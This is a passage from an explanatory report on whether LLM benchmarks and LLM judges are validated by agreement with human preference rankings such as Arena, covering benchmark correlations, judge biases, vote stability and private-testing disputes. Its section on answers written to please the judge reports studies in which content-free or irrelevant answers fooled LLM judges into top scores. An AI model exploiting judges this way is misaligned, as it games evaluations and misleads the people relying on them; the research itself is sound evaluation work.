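Five agents each built a substitute for each of the two benchmarks. Together, the ten substitutes correctly ordered 115 of 205 pairs of visible models (56%) and 117 of 230 pairs that included a hidden model (51%). In the worst case, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 14 of 20 visible pairs right but only 3 of the 22 pairs with a hidden model. However, five of the ten substitutes did better on the pairs with a hidden model than on the visible pairs, so the experiment doesn't show a consistent drop. Most of the substitutes were poor even on the models the agents could see.

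Three hidden models are also too few for a precise test, because misplacing one can affect up to nine pairs. Most of the pairs compare a hidden model with a visible one, which can conceal a failure to rank the new models against each other. Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench substitute ordered 15 of 22 pairs correctly, but it gave all three hidden models the same score. The reference rankings come from task results, so the experiment illustrates a testing method but does not measure how long agreement with human votes lasts.

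### Splitting models by release date

Testing a judge on randomly held-out models from the same period can miss problems that appear only with a new type of model. For a stricter test, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) groups models by half-year of release, calibrates an LLM judge on one group and uses it to estimate the abilities of the next. The judge compares only correct solutions to problems that the strongest earlier models had solved.

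The estimates did not generally become less accurate as the new models moved further ahead of the old ones. But the judge severely underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same half-year. Hiding the written reasoning roughly halved the error, so the longer answers did not fully explain it. This test measured ability, but a judge of human preference could fail similarly when models start to answer in a new style.

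*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from the results of earlier ones. The median error was 15.57% with one real score for the new model, 8.40% with five and 5.02% with ten. Adding a few scores for the new model helped more than adding data on more old models. If the same holds for human preference, benchmark makers should spend their money on new votes for recent models and recalculate agreement for those models separately.

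## Does agreement with people show that a benchmark measures what it claims?

Benchmark makers who report a high correlation with Arena usually rely on an argument with two premises:

1. People can recognise a good answer, so a ranking built from their votes reflects how good the models are.
2. The benchmark puts the models in nearly the same order as the votes do.

Agreement with people doesn't show that a benchmark measures quality, or something more specific such as reasoning or writing skill. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and more years of practice. A ranking by shoe size would agree fairly well with the teachers' ranking of readers, but it would be useless for comparing two children in the same class.

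Newer AI models trained with more computing power tend to be better at almost everything, so two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing.

### Most benchmarks agree with one another

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculated Spearman correlations between 17 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other abilities (its notes on method give the number as 15). The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although these two figures are reversed in the notes. Scores on a mathematics benchmark therefore typically correlate with scores on a coding benchmark nearly as strongly as with scores on another mathematics benchmark.

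Epoch AI warns that release dates affect these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which tests are more likely to rank differently. Some correlations may also be based on as few as five models.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of several scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models on five benchmarks, this average captured 90% of the variation, compared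 with 40% to 60% in typical human tests. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor behind 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that put the share at 65.6%.

A general factor this strong can produce Epoch AI's result by itself. If it explains 75% of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connects them, their correlation will be √0.75 × √0.75, or 0.75.

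The general-ability factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's main component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. If the trend is real, agreement with voters will become more informative, because general ability will explain less of that agreement.

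Human preference follows general ability too. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 160 ordinary benchmarks and paid more than 2,000 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. Among the best predictors were multiple-choice questions on nutrition and a word-sorting task, neither of which has much to do with chatting well. But the four models differ mainly in size, so any test that favours bigger models will rank them in much the same order.

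### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter way to use correlations, in which measures of the same concept should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of other concepts (discriminant validity). A high correlation with human votes is evidence only of convergent validity.

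Agreement with other benchmarks can make a benchmark look more valid than it is. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, a high score of 0.75 for agreement with others in its domain. But the four benchmarks used to calculate that score test academic knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. The 11 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so general ability could account for much of the agreement. Ranking models as a graduate-level exam does shouldn't count as evidence that a test measures emotional intelligence.

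*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of both kinds of validity. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose model rankings were uninformative or unreliable. They then labelled each remaining benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared the rankings.

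Benchmarks of the same ability agreed with one another, but no more than benchmarks of different abilities did. The difference in average correlation was 0.00 after excluding summarisation, which did stand apart. A "reasoning" benchmark's ranking of models was therefore, on average, as similar to a "knowledge" benchmark's ranking as to another reasoning benchmark's. Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not agree. Desai and colleagues don't treat that as proof that the benchmarks were poorly built, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

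They also looked for benchmarks whose labels don't match what they measure. One item in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23, ignoring the sign of the correlations). This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

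OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (the tendency to turn down harmless requests), passed the same test. Its ranking of models was much closer to those of other over-refusal benchmarks than to rankings by any ability Desai and colleagues tried. Most of their results held separately for models from before and after October 2024, so old, weak models don't explain those results.

A shared scoring method can also create agreement. In a regression on pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether both or neither used an LLM judge strongly predicted their correlation, while a shared concept added no predictive power. This is some reason for caution when makers validate one LLM-judged benchmark against another, but all the LLM-judged benchmarks in that analysis tested refusal, so the regression can barely separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the topic.

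### Comparison with an unrelated benchmark

One test of discriminant validity is whether a benchmark agrees with human votes more closely than an unrelated benchmark does on the same models. If a writing benchmark correlates with Arena at 0.90 and a mathematics exam does at 0.85, most of the 0.90 could come from the models' general ability.

A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains. Let b be the new benchmark, v the votes and u the unrelated benchmark. Then

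partial correlation = (r_bv − r_bu × r_vu) / √[(1 − r_bu²)(1 − r_vu²)]

Suppose the mathematics exam has a correlation of 0.85 with both the votes and the writing benchmark. If the writing benchmark's correlation with the votes is 0.90, their partial correlation after controlling for the exam is 0.64, so they share something beyond mathematical ability. If their correlation were 0.75, the partial correlation would be only 0.10. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction, which removes the general factor from every benchmark before comparing them.

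Published figures allow a rough version of this test for Arena-Hard-Auto. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared eight leading models on Arena, Arena-Hard-Auto and two benchmarks with answer keys, HELM and LiveBench. Arena-Hard-Auto had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with Arena. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's figures.

| Benchmark with answer key | Correlation with Arena | Correlation with Arena-Hard-Auto | What remains of the 0.81 |
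|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Arena-Hard-Auto passes this test because it agrees with voters more closely than the two answer-key benchmarks, HELM and LiveBench, and general ability explains little of that agreement. With only eight models, however, its lead could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark can also agree closely with human preferences without judging any open-ended answers. *MixEval* (2024) selects questions with known answers from older benchmarks to match what real users ask. It reported a higher correlation with Arena than any other benchmark in its comparison. A benchmark maker who wants to show that an LLM judge adds something should therefore compare the judged benchmark with a strong answer-key benchmark as well as a weak one.

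### Tastes that judges and voters share

The agreement that remains after such a comparison may arise because the judge and the voters both identify good open-ended answers, or because both favour long, confident answers with plenty of headings.

The correlation with votes can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the votes have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality and the benchmark has one of 0.9 with the votes. The benchmark's own correlation with quality could then be anything from 0.62 to 1. The lowest value comes from

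0.9 × 0.9 − √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)] = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

and it applies if the judge shares the voters' mistakes and exaggerates them. If both correlations were 0.7, the benchmark might have no correlation with quality at all.

LLM judges and people share some preferences. Arena has style control because its voters favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs where they reached a decision, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The paper notes that people also rate longer summaries more highly. This may not be a bias, since a longer summary can cover more. A preference for invented references is harder to justify, but they sway both LLM judges and people, as does rich formatting, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent,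 Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

Researchers separate taste from quality by changing the style of an answer while keeping its content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to that, at 53%, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is too small to show that people prefer formatting, but it suggests that those four judges exaggerate any preference people have. The judges differed more on padding. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred answers that were longer without being better, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet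 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and had GPT-4o mini score them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and shortening the answers cut it by 63%, but making one important fact in every answer false cut it by only 13%. The judge may have missed many of the errors rather than noticing them and giving them little weight. Human voters could miss them too, so a benchmark could match the votes closely and still reward wrong answers.

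### What happens when length no longer counts

AlpacaEval originally made no correction for length, partly because people had shown similar biases in the data its makers analysed. Its leaderboard then showed how easily developers could exploit the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It fits this equation to the judge's verdicts:

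log-odds of a win = model difference + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction effect

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on a given model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The instruction effect allows for a model doing better on some instructions than on others. Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero to get the corrected win rate.

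The length correction also tests the shared-taste explanation. Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length, so if AlpacaEval had agreed with Arena mainly because the judge and the voters both favored long answers, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have lowered the correlation. The correlation rose slightly, or at least did not fall. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with Arena's hard-prompt ranking was also slightly higher when Li and colleagues corrected both sides for length and formatting. A shared preference for length and formatting therefore probably doesn't explain most of the agreement in these two cases, though neither correction covers confidence or tone.

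### Answers written to please the judge

Agreement figures are based on ordinary models' answers, and they can be badly misleading when someone writes answers to exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a program could get top scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench by giving every prompt the same irrelevant answer, which no sensible voter would have preferred. All three benchmarks correlated well with human votes at the time. The program's win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5% even with length control.

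According to Dubois and colleagues, a good correlation with people's preferences is weak evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims. A feature such as length can predict those preferences well until developers start to optimise for it, and then stop predicting them.

Judges have since improved in some respects, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many still gave credit to answers with no content, even when given a correct answer for comparison. Retraining judges on examples of such answers made them more robust. In Soumik's tests, all five judges usually recognised incomplete answers, and none had more than a negligible preference for the answer shown first. But Soumik did not test answers designed to deceive a judge, so these results are weak evidence of how judges handle deliberate cheating. A benchmark maker can check for the crudest cheating by scoring a few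 empty or irrelevant answers along with the real ones.

### When disagreement with voters is a merit

Voters' preferences are a doubtful standard for judging a benchmark of mathematics or safety. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference-based evaluation rewards answers that seem helpful but does little to ensure that they are factually correct, honest or safe. If so, a benchmark of correctness should sometimes disagree with Arena.

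White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built *LiveBench* from 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, on subjects from mathematics to data analysis, to avoid both human votes and LLM judges. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard-Auto. White and colleagues tested 40 models of very different strength, which helps to explain the high correlations. Among the eight leading models that Feuer and colleagues compared, LiveBench's correlation with Arena was only 0.65.

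White and colleagues therefore looked at individual models. Two versions of GPT-4 did much better on Arena-Hard-Auto than on LiveBench, probably because GPT-4 was also the judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Arena than on LiveBench, and White and colleagues suggest that voters may have liked their style. But the Gemini models may instead have been better at tasks that LiveBench leaves out, such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, the paper's example of a request with no correct answer.

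Random scores would also disagree with voters, so disagreement isn't a merit in itself. A benchmark of correctness also needs to agree with other tests of correctness. Among the eight leading models, LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with HELM. This is encouraging, though the agreement may partly reflect that both benchmarks use answer keys.

A safety benchmark may disagree with voters because it works. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. When a model refuses a visitor's harmless request, the visitor will probably vote for the other model, so a cautious model could do well on a refusal benchmark and badly on Arena. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on safety prompts and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, people's preferences among the four Llama models ran opposite to most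 benchmark scores. A safety benchmark that closely matched a general preference ranking would therefore deserve some suspicion.

### When preference is part of quality

For many chatbot requests, though, preference is part of what the benchmark should measure. If a tenant wants a contract clause explained, an answer is better if the tenant finds it clear. It also has to be correct, but an expert who graded only correctness would overlook that clarity. Length and formatting can also help, since some readers want the detail and others need a table.

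Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, give this reply some support. They estimated how much different features of an answer contributed to about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an LLM judge to score accuracy from 0 to 10. Users valued accuracy most. Style mattered too, and users differed widely in how much they cared about each.

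They then simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers. Using both the prompt and the user's tastes, it would choose an answer that people prefer to that of the best all-round model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. Using only the prompt, it would do so 54% of the time. The personalised service also chose models with lower average benchmark scores than Gemini's (63 against 70 on an index of standard tests). Fradkin and colleagues predicted these results with a statistical model and did not test them on live users. They also found that for 53% of users, at least one other model would be a better single choice than Gemini. So even if a benchmark correctly identified the voters' overall favourite, following it would give about half of these people the wrong model.

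Voters on different platforms also reward different things. On *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, the effect of answer length on votes was 0.141, compared with about 0.25 on Arena. SciArena voters preferred citations that supported the claim. On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare answers based on web searches, irrelevant citations attracted votes almost as well as supporting ones. A benchmark that agrees closely with SciArena could therefore disagree with one that agrees closely with Search Arena about which model uses its sources well.

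## How far can the human ranking itself be trusted?

### How often people agree

In 2024, LMSYS checked Arena's votes against expert judgment. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the answers from 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, without knowing which model had written each answer. They looked up facts online and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original users in 73% to 83% of battles and with each other in 79% to 90%.

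LMSYS says the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no correct answer. It attributes most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users' mistakes, such as missing a factual error.

These agreement rates overstate how well users and experts agreed, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Users preferred it to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time. If that figure counts only outright wins, a rule that always picked GPT-4 Turbo would have matched the users more often than either expert did (73% and 78%). The kappas between users and experts, which correct for chance agreement, range from about 0 to 0.4 when ties are ignored.

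Two newer studies found better agreement on tasks where people can see the result. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), voters run code from two models before choosing between them. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of these conversations, and their kappas with the original voters were 0.61 and 0.72. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people compared animations of moving dots meant to look like a living figure.

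| Comparison | Voters and experts agreed | Two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| LMSYS, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* | 84.3% to 88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. Slight preferences were especially inconsistent, so the researchers tested models only on the strong ones.

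### The best score a judge can get

These disagreements limit how often an LLM judge can match individual votes. Suppose a share q of voters would prefer the first of two answers. The judge does best by picking the majority's favourite, which matches a random voter with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. Two random voters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

If voters split 89 to 11 on every pair of answers, any two of them agree about 80% of the time, and the best possible judge matches 89% of votes. They would also agree 80% of the time if they were unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, but then the best judge would match only 80%. In general, if two voters agree at a rate a and there are no ties,

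a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A judge can match voters' choices somewhat more often than voters match each other's. If people repeat their own choices 68% of the time, the highest rate at which a judge can match them is between 68% and 80%, even if it models their tastes perfectly.

The best judge that Frick and colleagues tested matched 68.6% of Arena votes, which may be close to the limit. If two visitors would agree on 60% of those battles, no judge could match more than 72% of the votes. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with LMSYS's users in 75.6% of battles against each opponent, about as often as the experts did. If a benchmark maker reports 95% agreement with single votes on open-ended questions, the test pairs were probably easy, or the ones people disagreed about had been removed.

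Inconsistent votes can still produce a stable ranking if there are enough of them. On *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas written by AI models, reviewers agreed on overall quality in only 56.8% of repeated comparisons. Yet rankings based on a random half of the reviewers had an average Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This correlation slightly overstates the stability because the full ranking includes those same reviewers' votes.

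### Two votes that changed first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal could change a ranking's leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Testing the removal of every pair of votes would require refitting the Bradley-Terry model about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead use calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the model to check whether the order changes, so every reversal they report is real. The method can miss some reversals. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

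In both of the removed votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such a loss as very unlikely, so it lowers the score more than a loss to a close rival. But for a model with 4,000 battles, mostly against evenly matched opponents, removing one such loss raises the score by only about 0.17 Arena points. Removing two could overturn a lead of only about a third of a point, at which the leader would be expected to win 50.05% of battles against the second-placed model.

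| Votes or results | Removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is steadier because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. But it is also fairly steady with an LLM judge, so the experts can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 in first place and an early Claude in second. These two models are very different, so they are less likely to be nearly tied than two versions of the same model.

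Removing the votes that most affect the ranking is a different test from measuring ordinary sampling error. Confidence intervals estimate how much results would vary between random samples of votes, and a random sample is very unlikely to omit exactly the two most influential votes. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, compared with 97 when they removed 0.1%.

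The result shows that first place was almost a tie, as a reader would already have suspected from the confidence intervals. Ranking the models by those intervals doesn't entirely solve the problem, because removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, was still enough to change which models shared first place.

If the human ranking puts the top two of 20 models in the wrong order, a benchmark's pairwise accuracy changes by about half a percentage point, which usually matters little to the benchmark's maker. The error matters much more to someone who claims that the benchmark "correctly identifies the best model".

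### One ranking for many tastes

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. They compared each person's ranking with the overall one, using only the models that person had seen. The average Spearman correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for choosing a model.

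Sparse data could explain much of this. Users had an average of 59 prompts across 20 models, so a typical model had only about six battles per user. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, users with identical tastes would have an average correlation of roughly 0.6 with the overall ranking, and less if they had cast fewer votes. Noise could therefore account for most of the gap between 1 and the Elo figure of 0.43.

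The Bradley-Terry figure is harder to interpret. The formula gives no finite score to a model that has won or lost all its battles, which often happens with so few votes. Elo is less affected because each battle moves a rating only a little. Each user's Elo ratings come only from that user's votes, so smoothing can only pull the models towards their common starting point. It can't pull a user's ranking towards the overall one and hide real differences, as Gârbacea and colleagues argue it does. If these people had no preferences in common with everyone else, the Elo correlation should also have been near zero. The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is so much lower than the Elo one that a problem in the calculation is also possible.

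Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from their topics and writing style. The predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than giving everyone the average ranking. This is limited evidence of real differences in taste, because they tested the predictions on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models.

Larger studies provide better evidence that tastes differ. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. It reports that roughly two-thirds of the votes with a winner cancel out, because another voter chose the other model in the same pair. That alone doesn't show that tastes differ, since 90% of votes would cancel out even if every voter had the same 55% chance of preferring one model in a pair.

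The differences between languages are more informative. When Moondra and colleagues ranked the models separately by language, the scores spread out much further than in random groups of votes, and the rankings predicted each language's votes better. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But some of these groups are very small. The researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, and tested the predictions on the same votes used to make the rankings. The data also didn't identify voters, so one inconsistent person looks the same as two people who disagree.

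Users' tastes very likely do differ, given these results and Fradkin and colleagues' estimate that about half of users would be better off with a model other than the overall favourite. But this evidence doesn't show that tastes differ nearly as much as a correlation of 0.04 suggests.

One vote per user isn't enough to determine which model has the higher average benefit, however many users vote. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A and choose it 85% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer model B and choose it 97% of the time. A wins 52% of votes, but the average strength of preference, measured in log-odds, favours B. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that Arena's first 240,000 votes came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

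Aiyer and Shao prove that asking the same person to repeat a comparison can solve this, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the models get closer. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose a different ranking method in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. It is meant to ensure that no large group of users prefers some lower-ranked model to every model at the top. They found that Arena's usual method can fail this test on real votes.

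LMSYS expected most of Arena's visitors to be AI hobbyists and researchers. A benchmark maker with different users should therefore choose a narrower reference, such as Arena's ranking for those users' language or subject, even though it has fewer votes.

### Private testing

Companies can also influence the ranking by choosing which versions of their models receive a published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. Its lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The paper found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10 active between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories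 in that period.

Picking the highest of many scores also favors versions that scored well by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. In its own simulation, LMArena found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which would disappear as new votes came in.

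LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good entries would score about 13 points too high on average. But an extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model into a tie for third in Arena's ranking of November 22, 2026.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They entered the same version of a Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and with intervals that wide, a 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap just large enough to suggest a real difference.

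The two sides disagree most about how to interpret real differences like this. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if "best" means the version that Arena's visitors like most. It is a problem for someone who uses Arena to judge general quality, because a company that tests 27 versions can fit its model to those visitors' preferences much more closely than a company that tests only one. New votes would remove the effect of luck, but the company would keep this advantage.

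Companies also had unequal access to Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed an 8.8% figure for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the researchers' own figures for public-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

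"The Leaderboard Illusion" tests whether training on Arena data helps by comparing three copies of a model trained on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts, and the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won on 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, didn't improve. LMArena correctly points out that an LLM judge decided these wins, so the experiment doesn't show a gain among human voters. The result should still concern benchmark makers, because Arena-Hard-Auto took its prompts from Arena. Training on Arena data could therefore raise a model's position on both rankings and make them agree for a reason unrelated to general quality.

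### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private test result, limit the number of versions per company, retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for battles more fairly and list every retired model. They had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts and opponents, which makes the Bradley-Terry assumption that all comparisons happen under similar conditions less plausible.

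LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised changes. Under Arena's policy, as updated on April 30, 2026, a public list records all retired models, and a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't say how many votes are enough, although LMArena had earlier proposed 2,000.

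Companies can still test several versions privately, and Arena still shares the results only with them. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Benchmark makers can partly protect themselves by leaving preliminary scores out of the reference ranking.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. Meta had entered an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the one users could download.

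In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena acknowledged that Meta had customised the model to appeal to voters and should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the ranking and promised to tighten its rules. A company that gives Arena's visitors early access to a named model must now confirm in writing that it will release the same one. If it doesn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

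The voters may have judged the answers they saw well, but their votes were wrongly attributed to a different model. An automated benchmark that tested the public Maverick could have disagreed with Arena that week and been right. Benchmark makers should check that both rankings used the same version of a model before counting a disagreement as an error.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Some votes are careless, and a few people may vote to help a particular model. If the careless votes are random, they shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order on average, though models with similar scores can still swap places. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

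Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. According to the same review, a few hundred among 1.7 million votes could significantly change the top of the ranking. Defences include requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for unusual voting patterns.

Such patterns are hard to detect reliably. In a small test in 2024, LMSYS compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same models. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 13 of the 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and 1 of the 25 normal users. Arena has changed its filters since then, so these figures don't describe its current protection.

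Paid studies have careless participants too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came from a participant who had failed an attention check, or involved behaviour that looked abnormal.

### Arena's income from the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university project and is now a business. In September 2025 it started selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' judgments, to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

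Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though none of these reports suggests that a payment has changed a ranking. Arena has a strong reason to stay honest, because its evaluations would be worth much less if people stopped trusting its ranking. But it also has a reason to please large customers in ways that are less visible than the scores, such as allowing them more private testing or sharing more data with them.

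Arena says anyone can audit the ranking, since it has published its code and some of its votes. Outsiders can use these to check the method and recalculate the ranking for the published votes. They can't recalculate the current ranking, because Arena releases only a fraction of the data. They also can't see the results of private tests.

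## How much do scores change between runs, and how many runs are enough?

When an evaluator repeats a run with the same settings, the score usually changes, by about a point on some benchmarks and more than ten on others. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the uncertainty about how the model would do on different items, which is often larger. The number of runs needed therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

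### Where the variation comes from

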